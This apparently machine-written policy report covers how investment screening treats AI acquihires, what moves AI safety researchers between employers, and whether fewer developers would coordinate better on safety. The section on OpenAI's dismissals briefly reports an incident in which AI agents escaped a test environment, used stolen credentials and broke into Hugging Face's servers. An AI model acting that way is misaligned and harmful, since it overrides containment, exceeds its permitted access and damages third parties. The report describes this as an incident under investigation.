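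CFIUS may find it easier to review a licensing deal if the buyer also takes a stake in the developer, as Nvidia did when it bought about 8 per cent of Poolside alongside a licence. If a foreign buyer did the same, CFIUS could review the stake, provided the buyer also received a board seat or access to technical information and the developer was a TID business. Officials could then consider the licence and the hiring as part of the same risk.

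If the developer is British, the buyer must notify the government of a takeover. The government can also review a licence, but the buyer doesn't have to give notice of one, so it could complete the licence and hire the staff before ministers heard of the deal. Ministers could still call in the licence afterwards.

In Britain, the uncertain part is whether the Act covers the hiring. Employees are not assets under the Act, although their know-how might count if a contract gave the buyer the right to use it. Ministers could also argue that the buyer had gained material influence over what remained of the developer, particularly if it provided credit and technical support, as Microsoft did for Inflection. The CMA's finding that a team can be an enterprise would not directly help ministers, because it concerns a different law. Even if ministers cancelled the licence, the 70 engineers could still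 work for the buyer.

British ministers might have had power over the licence in the Inflection deal, because Inflection supplied Pi to users in Britain and the Act applies to buyers of any nationality. There is no public sign that they considered it.

If the developer is Chinese, the buyer must file for the takeover. After the Manus order, Chinese officials could treat the licence and the hiring as a single deal, especially since influence over a company's staff and technology can count as control. It is less clear whether a non-exclusive licence is an "investment". Officials may not need to settle that question, since they can also use controls on technology exports and their new powers over technical experts who go abroad.

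| Part of the deal | CFIUS | NSI Act | China's Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of all the shares | Reviewable, filing probably voluntary | Reviewable, buyer must notify | Reviewable, buyer must file |
| Licence alone | Outside | Reviewable, no duty to notify | Uncertain |
| Hiring alone | Outside | Probably outside | Probably outside, but other Chinese rules may apply |
| Licence and hiring together | Uncertain | Licence reviewable, hiring uncertain | Probably reviewable |

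### Export rules and private contracts

A foreign buyer in the United States would still face export controls. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in an office in California. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An American engineer who moved to a foreign company could need a licence before explaining a controlled chip design to a foreign colleague.

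The rule protects AI models much less. The general licence requirement for model weights ended in November 2026, and anyone may share published research. What an engineer remembers about training a model efficiently may not be on the control list. The Commerce Department could impose a requirement on a particular developer's models by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, but it would have to act before the information had spread.

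Private law provides another limit, because employees normally owe their former employer a duty to keep its trade secrets. Inflection could have sued if its staff had used its confidential methods at Microsoft, so Microsoft wanted the licence and the waiver. These protections belong to the company, which can sell them. Inflection gave up its claims for about 5 per cent of what Microsoft paid.

### Proposals to close the gap

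In January 2026 Ferguson said in an interview that the FTC was "beginning to look very closely" at these deals and at whether companies had designed them to avoid filing. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, a law firm commentary, reports that he raised the possibility of new guidance but doubted that formal rules were the best answer. The HSR Act applies when someone acquires shares or assets, and he left open when hiring a team counts as such an acquisition. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal have urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse such deals if they break competition law.

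Reuters, citing the New York Times, reports that the Justice Department began investigating Nvidia's Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it and has sent the company a formal request for information. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal, and it may find that the company did nothing wrong. Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system rewarding innovation.

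Past penalties have been small. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle a case over how they had structured the sale of a Toshiba subsidiary. Toshiba sold all the subsidiary's voting shares for $900, while Canon paid $6 billion for a single non-voting share. A $5 million fine would be about 0.03 per cent of what Nvidia paid Groq.

Fridman argues that the FTC could require filings under the existing law by treating know-how as an asset. When competition authorities order merging companies to sell part of their business, the orders already list know-how among the things to be sold. One such order defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". She reasons that if a company can be made to sell this knowledge, another company can acquire it.

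She proposes that officials look at the total payment under any label, the share of staff who move, and whether the buyer takes over the start-up's former work. She would not base the rule on the licence alone, because lawyers could easily get around it. For example, Microsoft could have paid $30 million for the licence and $620 million for the waiver.

The Inflection deal meets all three tests. Poolside is harder to classify. Nvidia paid billions and hired 109 people, but the founders stayed and the company is still operating. Character.AI shows why Fridman does not want a minimum percentage of staff. Google paid $2.7 billion but hired only the founders and 30 others, which suggests those few people were most of what it wanted.

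Her legal argument is plausible but untested. In 2015, an appeals court let the FTC treat some transfers of drug patent rights as asset purchases, but it deferred to the agency under a doctrine the Supreme Court has since abandoned. A federal court has also struck down the FTC's latest version of the merger filing form. American Action Forum recommends that the FTC study why companies choose this structure before writing guidance, and warns that aggressive enforcement could discourage investment in start-ups.

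The head of Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, wants to lower the price threshold for reviewing deals from €400 million to €300 million and to count a company's likely future business in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr. The second change might have allowed the authority to review the Inflection deal. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, wants the power to examine deals below the normal thresholds.

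All of these proposals concern competition. They would give officials earlier notice of a deal, but an authority that applied the CMA's reasoning could still approve it. They also would not settle whether CFIUS can review a foreign company that licenses and hires in the same way.

### The freedom to change jobs

Critics of these proposals point out that competition between employers is good for employees. AI researchers have negotiated pay packages worth as much as $250 million, and if officials delayed a group of them from moving to a new employer, they would protect the start-up at the staff's expense. The American Action Forum adds that harm to consumers is difficult to show if the staff can leave their new employer whenever they like. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, is more concerned, because a dominant company may hire people mainly to keep them away from its rivals.

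Fridman replies that she would not regulate hiring by itself. Her rule would depend on the large payment to the start-up, which shows that the buyer is getting more than individual recruits. She compares these payments with AI licences that cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year. That benchmark is rough because those licences are for data, not for a company's models and code. Still, $620 million for a non-exclusive licence is difficult to explain unless the staff were part of the deal.

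A rule of this kind would leave each engineer free to resign, but a buyer could avoid a filing by hiring the team and paying the start-up nothing. The buyer would then risk a lawsuit over trade secrets, and the start-up's investors and remaining employees would lose the money that now compensates them.

Something similar has already happened in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt blocked the ticketing company CTS Eventim from buying Four Artists, a booking agency. Wolters Kluwer's *Hire And Higher?* recounts that CTS Eventim then set up a new company and hired most of the agency's staff. The authority found that merger control did not apply.

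## Where AI safety researchers work and what moves them

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Narrowly defined, they are technical staff who try to make models behave as intended, work out what happens inside them, or test them for dangerous abilities. Some counts also include people who work on policy, misuse or ordinary reliability. Like the engineers in the licensing deals, safety researchers can resign and take what they know to another employer.

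### How many there are

The most detailed recent count of safety staff by employer is a rough estimate in Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff in total, or 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

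Mentat objects that the count does not define safety work. A company that counts its content moderation engineers will seem to have a much larger safety team than one that counts only alignment researchers, so the figures are a weak basis for ranking the four companies.

Another method is to count publications. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from major companies and universities, about one in eight, as safety and reliability research. Its definition of this research is broad and includes problems that appear after a product's release. Counting publications misses unpublished work and can credit one paper to several institutions.

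MATS Research, which trains safety researchers, commissioned a census of the field in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes by the contractor who gathered the data, explains why the total is hard to determine. The contractor relied almost entirely on public information, found the same people listed at several organisations, and had to guess what share of some groups' work concerned AI. The notes also support Olson's low figure for xAI, since the contractor concluded that xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek "basically don't have safety teams".

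None of these counts sorts people by city. The locations of the main employers suggest two centres, the San Francisco Bay Area and London. OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR are based in the Bay Area. London is home to DeepMind's long-standing safety team and the British government's AI Security Institute. But an employer's headquarters does not show where each researcher works. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* gives regional figures for the United States, but they cover AI development jobs in general. Such data could not show whether a takeover had moved 20 safety researchers from London to California.

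### Departures from OpenAI

The most consequential known move by safety researchers was the departure from OpenAI that led to Anthropic's founding in 2021. Contrary Research lists eight former OpenAI employees among the founders, including Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice-president of safety and policy. Dario Amodei has since said that it made more sense to pursue their own vision with people they trusted than to argue with somebody else's. They apparently left because of concerns about trust in their employer. The move made frontier AI capability less concentrated by company, because it produced a second frontier developer, but did not change its concentration by country.

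In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned and joined Anthropic. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety. That month Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might be helping Anthropic recruit. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had just said that Altman gave the board misleading information about the company's safety practices.

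Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left the same month and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has offices in California and Israel. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, the company has raised about $3 billion and has an estimated 50 employees. Its public output consists of a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants, and it is hard to say how many of its employees work on safety in the narrow sense.

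### Government and independent testers

The British AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, recruited senior staff from developers whose models it tests. Early hires included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Access to models is a more plausible reason for these moves than pay, since developers let the institute test some systems before release and the government cannot match the salaries at large AI companies.

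People also move from public bodies and independent groups into companies. Jasmine Wang led a team at the British institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Mikita Balesni helped found the testing group Apollo Research in 2023 before joining OpenAI. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) describes his move from a charitable funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, which is work that few employers other than AI developers could offer.

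In late August 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and arranged to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, and that the public cannot see what happens inside the companies. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

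Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September drew public attention. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he left over the danger of human extinction. Coxon had worked on training models, so a count of departing safety researchers should exclude him.

None of these people gave pay as a reason. That is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because people who leave on principle usually have more reason to publish an essay about it than people who leave for a higher salary. Some safety researchers have skills that any developer would want, so higher offers may have led some of them to change jobs. Measuring the effect of pay would require salary and job records both for people who moved quietly and for those who explained why.

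### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, a former Anthropic researcher. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's most sensitive safety investigation of the year. In July, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, used stolen credentials and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

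OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the company said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations. The company did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

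The three researchers answered on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said they had acted within the company's working norms, and gave an account of each case:

- Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety gave a reason only verbally: the way Korbak had communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation was under way.
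- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to human monitoring. The letter says that senior people at OpenAI supported this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material.

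They also denied leaking information to a news site that had reported on OpenAI's less easily monitored models. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denies this and says it still stands by its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. A company may have a real confidentiality rule and start enforcing it against contacts it used to tolerate. Wang doesn't dispute opening the email, only what it meant. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the policies, the messages and the findings of OpenAI's investigation, none of which the company has published.

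The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to reduce METR's access. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside assessors working inside the company. It is much harder to tell whether the remaining staff now speak less freely.

### Security reviews, visas and travel limits

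None of these moves followed a security review. The researchers apparently moved because they distrusted their employer, wanted to work independently, were drawn by the new job or, at OpenAI, had lost the company's trust. CFIUS's secrecy probably doesn't hide a large relocation, because colleagues would notice, but it could hide a smaller effect. For example, a foreign researcher might lose a job because a security agreement restricts who may hold certain positions, without anyone outside the company learning why.

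Export controls came closer to affecting safety staff directly. For about two weeks under the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter, Anthropic's foreign safety researchers could not work on the Mythos or Fable models without a licence. If that had continued, some of them would have had a strong reason to change employers, even though Anthropic's ownership had not changed.

Immigration rules probably influence where researchers live much more than investment screening does. The best recent data cover elite AI researchers in general. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors whose papers were accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It compared the countries where they earned their undergraduate degrees with the countries where they now work.

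| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers working in the United States | 46 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Share working in China | 27 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Share of Chinese-educated researchers working in China | 57 per cent | 69 per cent |

Carnegie attributes the rise in the last row to a booming job market in China and tighter American visa rules, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. Chinese-educated researchers made up 57 per cent of the 2025 group. If they had stayed in China at the 2022 rate, which was also 57 per cent, about another 7 per cent of the whole group would have been working elsewhere.

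It is uncertain how much of that is due to visas. The restriction Carnegie cites dates from 2020, so it was already in force for the 2022 figures, though its effect could have grown as affected students graduated. Carnegie also used a much larger sample in 2025, which makes small changes harder to interpret. Chinese researchers still moved to the United States in large numbers. For every American-educated researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-educated researchers worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

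Visa costs may also push foreign researchers towards the largest companies. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. A frontier developer could easily pay that for a safety researcher, but a small independent group might not be able to.

China's travel limits affect individuals more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. Two of Manus's founders reportedly received similar advice during the dispute with Meta.

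Limits on leaving China are a stronger barrier than a visa rule for the people they cover, because a researcher who can't leave can't take a job in London or Singapore either. They probably cover far fewer people than visa rules do. The reported cases involve founders and staff of leading companies, who may not be typical of Chinese AI researchers, and none involves safety researchers specifically.

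### What a new owner can change without moving anyone

A takeover can weaken a safety team even if all its members keep their jobs. Suppose a developer's safety team can delay the release of a model until it passes certain tests. A buyer could limit the team to giving advice, so the same people would run the same tests but could no longer delay a release. DeepMind's founders wanted their ethics board to guard against something similar.

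Computing power matters for the same reason. Safety researchers need it to train experimental models and test large ones, and a new owner can assign it to products instead. Leike's complaint shows that this can happen without a takeover, since OpenAI had not changed hands. An owner can also delay publications or require approval before staff talk to outside testers. The dispute over Korbak's contacts with METR shows how much such rules can affect a safety researcher's work.

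A richer owner may instead give a safety team more staff and equipment. There is little public evidence on whether takeovers help or harm safety teams. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked xAI seventh among the developers it grades, down from fourth, a few months after xAI's merger with SpaceX. The merger may have contributed to the drop, but xAI already had almost no safety staff to lose. Meta rose from sixth to fourth over the same period without a change of owner.

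Security conditions could add to the problem. If CFIUS approved a foreign takeover on condition that the developer share no technical information abroad, that might also stop the developer's safety team from publishing methods or giving the British institute access to a model. Officials could write exceptions for safety research, but only if they thought of them while negotiating the agreement.

Judging whether a sale reduced a safety team's influence would require records, from before and after the sale, of the team's share of computing power, the releases it delayed, and the papers that managers approved or held back. No frontier developer publishes all of these records, so outsiders might not notice if a safety team lost most of its influence but kept the same number of staff.

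## Whether fewer AI developers would coordinate better on safety

A developer with a strong safety team may still cut its precautions if it expects a rival to release a better model first. Developers could avoid such a race by agreeing on common tests or a slower pace, and two companies can usually agree more easily than ten. Some researchers therefore see a safety benefit in having few frontier developers, while others worry more about the power those few would hold.

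Investment screening can affect how many developers there are and which governments they answer to. A government that blocks a foreign takeover may prevent two developers from merging.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

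Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on how hostile the teams are, from hostility 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to hostility 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose the maximum capability is 2, hostility is 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005, however many rivals it has. The extra risk matters to the team only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, which cancels the gain. Both teams keep safety at 1, so there is no risk of disaster.

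With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time. The expected loss from the same cut is now 0.002, less than the gain, so all five teams reduce their safety. As they do, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The cuts stop when safety reaches 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster. For any number of teams in this case, safety equals the maximum capability divided by the product of hostility and the number of teams, capped at 1.

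The table shows how the risk changes when teams know more and when five teams are less hostile to each other. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, with a maximum capability of 2 throughout.

| What each team knows | Two teams, hostility 1 | Five teams, hostility 1 | Five teams, hostility 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 60 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Only its own capability | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | 17 per cent |
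| Every team's capability | 42 per cent | 67 per cent | 27 per cent |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to stay competitive, and it may win if its rivals are weak too. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. Public information can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when hostility between teams and the maximum capability are both low.

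Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. If the maximum capability is 10 instead of 2 and hostility is 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Hostility can matter more than the number of teams. In the table, five teams with a hostility of 0.25 are never more dangerous than two teams with a hostility of 1, and they are safer whenever teams have some information. A merger that leaves two bitter rivals could therefore be more dangerous than having five developers who are less hostile to each other.

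The information result concerns capability, so it is not a reason to oppose letting outsiders check a developer's precautions. The model also leaves out binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that better coordination could let teams agree to take more precautions than they would choose in a race.

### A single developer could still move too fast

In the race model, a team with no rivals takes full precautions because it would bear all the losses from a disaster. Later economic models compare the race with what a benevolent planner would choose after counting everyone's gains and losses. That comparison suggests removing rivals may not be enough to ensure safety.

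Suppose a developer would earn 100 by releasing a system today with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, 95 by releasing it in one year with a 5 per cent risk, or 90 by releasing it in two years with a 1 per cent risk. It earns nothing if disaster occurs. Its expected earnings are 80, 90.25 and 89.1, so a developer without rivals waits one year. A planner who also counts a public loss of 1,000 from a disaster calculates expected values of −120, 40.25 and 79.1, and so waits two years.

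If a second, identical developer enters and the first to release takes the whole market, each tries to release before the other, until both release today. In this example, reducing the number of developers from two to one adds a year of caution, but adding a second year would require regulation or legal liability.

### The case for few developers

An agreement is more likely to hold if fewer companies can break it. If each company has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, an agreement between two companies holds 81 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 59 per cent for five companies and 35 per cent for ten.

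Fewer developers are also easier to monitor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes institutions for AI modelled on those that govern nuclear technology. He argues that regulators could focus on the five to ten largest companies, because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear item has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that officials can follow a small number of frontier companies without a large increase in staff.

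Both arguments depend on frontier AI staying expensive to develop. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributing training across many sites reduced the need for large data centres. Ball expects a capability that is costly today to become about ten times cheaper within a year. So an agreement among a few leading developers may control who first reaches a dangerous capability without controlling who has it two years later.

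A developer with a large lead can also give up some of it to be more careful about safety. In the race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by hostility, again up to 1. With a maximum capability of 2, the average lead is about 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But the developer could use a larger lead to earn more money instead of improving safety.

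### The case against

A developer with no serious rival could set prices, refuse customers or ignore safety complaints with little fear of losing business. Ball notes that people with very different politics object to any group having absolute control over AI. The risk would be greater if the developer were close to one government, since each might be reluctant to expose the other's mistakes.

A company's internal promises are a weak substitute for outside checks, as DeepMind's founders found with their ethics board. Staff who object can resign, but they need somewhere else to do the same work. Researchers who left OpenAI could start Anthropic because no single company controlled the field.

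Competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in that practice. Amodei benefits from this account, but the mechanism is plausible, and it requires more than one employer. The European Union's top competition official has also argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

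When there are at least two developers, rivals can find failures that a developer's own staff miss. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025. If the world relied on a single developer's models, everyone would also be exposed to the same undetected flaw.

The effect on theft is less clear. With one developer, there would be fewer data centres and staff to protect, but a successful thief would get the world's most advanced system. Belfield, citing research by the think tank RAND, writes that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. He proposes moving frontier training into a joint project of the United States and its allies, with stronger security than any company has. That would be safer only if security improved before the consolidation.

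### One country or several

A merger between two American developers leaves one fewer party to any domestic agreement, but it does not change the rivalry between the United States and China. It may also be unnecessary for safety, because Congress can impose the same limit on five American companies as on two, and American courts can enforce it against all of them. Having fewer domestic developers helps most when there is no law and companies must rely on voluntary promises.

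No legislature or court has authority over every developer when they are in different countries. An international agreement needs governments that want it and some way to check compliance. If all frontier developers were in one country, that country could regulate them without a treaty, but every other country would depend on its decisions. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that outcome if the developers are elsewhere.

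The race model assumes that all teams are equally hostile to each other, which does not fit this situation. Two American developers may compete fiercely for customers, but each would probably prefer the other's success to a disaster. Their government may view a Chinese developer's success differently, and so may Anthropic, which wants democracies to shape the rules for AI.

### Joint safety work among American developers

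American developers have cooperated on several kinds of safety work without merging. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the forum supports independent research through a safety fund and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. Members have published few details of how the arrangement works, so its achievements are hard to judge.

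Felstead lists further ways for developers to work together, such as reporting accidents and near misses to each other, sharing computing power for safety tests, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Most of these do little to reduce a developer's commercial lead, but a pause could reduce it a great deal. No group of frontier developers is publicly known to have agreed to one.

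In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may spread better practices, but it does not slow anyone down.

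### Why a joint pause may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could be condemned automatically, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

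The danger depends on how the developers design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that works as follows:

- Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
- A developer whose model fails pauses work on it and notifies the others.
- The other developers pause work on similar models.
- Work resumes once the problem has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

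If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the developers carries the most risk. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The commitments and checks that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

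Safety may not be a valid defence to an antitrust claim. In a case about an engineers' professional society, the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat the risk of an AI catastrophe differently, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and suits by individual states.

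On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's first call for a slower pace, a plaintiff named Buist sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over an alleged pact to slow development. Hetzscholdt (2026) published a commentary that ChatGPT wrote about the suit. It finds public evidence of coordination but no proof of an unlawful cartel.

A merger would avoid this problem, because the Sherman Act's ban on agreements does not stop one company from slowing its own work. Competition law could thus allow a merged developer to slow down while forbidding two separate developers from agreeing to do the same. Merger control might still block the deal, and the merged company could later abandon its caution.

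### Exemptions and guidance

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned whether companies that seek both more regulation and an exemption are sincere. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

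Some proposals are narrower. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to exempt the sharing of threat information. The bill would help developers warn each other about attacks but would not cover a pause. Ball would have a government body or private regulator pass safety information between companies so they don't have to exchange it directly.

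In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of competition experts whether safety agreements needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance, including prompt answers from regulators about specific plans. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that hurt competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

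Felstead regards legislation as the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals. This would work as well with six developers as with two.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate pause, but they worried that nobody could organise one if it became necessary, because each company and country was under strong pressure not to slow down alone.

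Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party is better off if all hold back but loses if it holds back alone. Companies would therefore want proof that their rivals had also slowed down, and rules that applied to everyone at the same time.

Amodei offered a plan in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors, and that a more capable group of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. His plan had three parts:

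- outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier developer;
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among developers in democratic countries;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic adopted the first part on its own. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

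Amodei's November essay sets out principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

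Critics object to who would set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A common speed limit could protect its lead. That is a good reason for public officials to set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit would be harmful. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects regulation on the grounds that a regulator would create long approval queues and handicap the United States against China.

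It is uncertain whether Congress will pass a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were received without enthusiasm outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for legislation, but that the White House may resist it.

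These events suggest that the number of American developers is not the main obstacle to coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. The leaders of three of the most important developers had thus publicly welcomed a slower pace, but no joint limit followed. Competition law, the lack of a way to check compliance and fear of China would still hinder an agreement if there were only two developers.

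### Would separate American and Chinese groups make agreement harder?

Vetoes on foreign takeovers help keep American and Chinese developers under separate ownership. This could make a safety agreement between the two governments easier, because each would have clear authority over its own companies. Both governments have shown that they can act quickly. The Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and Chinese officials made Meta give up Manus. If an American company owned a leading Chinese laboratory, the two governments might give the laboratory conflicting orders, and neither could promise that it would comply.

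Separation could also increase hostility and suspicion. A jointly owned developer would have managers and engineers in both countries who knew what the other side was building. Without them, each government must rely on spies, published models and guesses. Small shareholdings would do little to replace these contacts. Even a fund with stakes in several rival developers, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX, has too few shares to make them cooperate.

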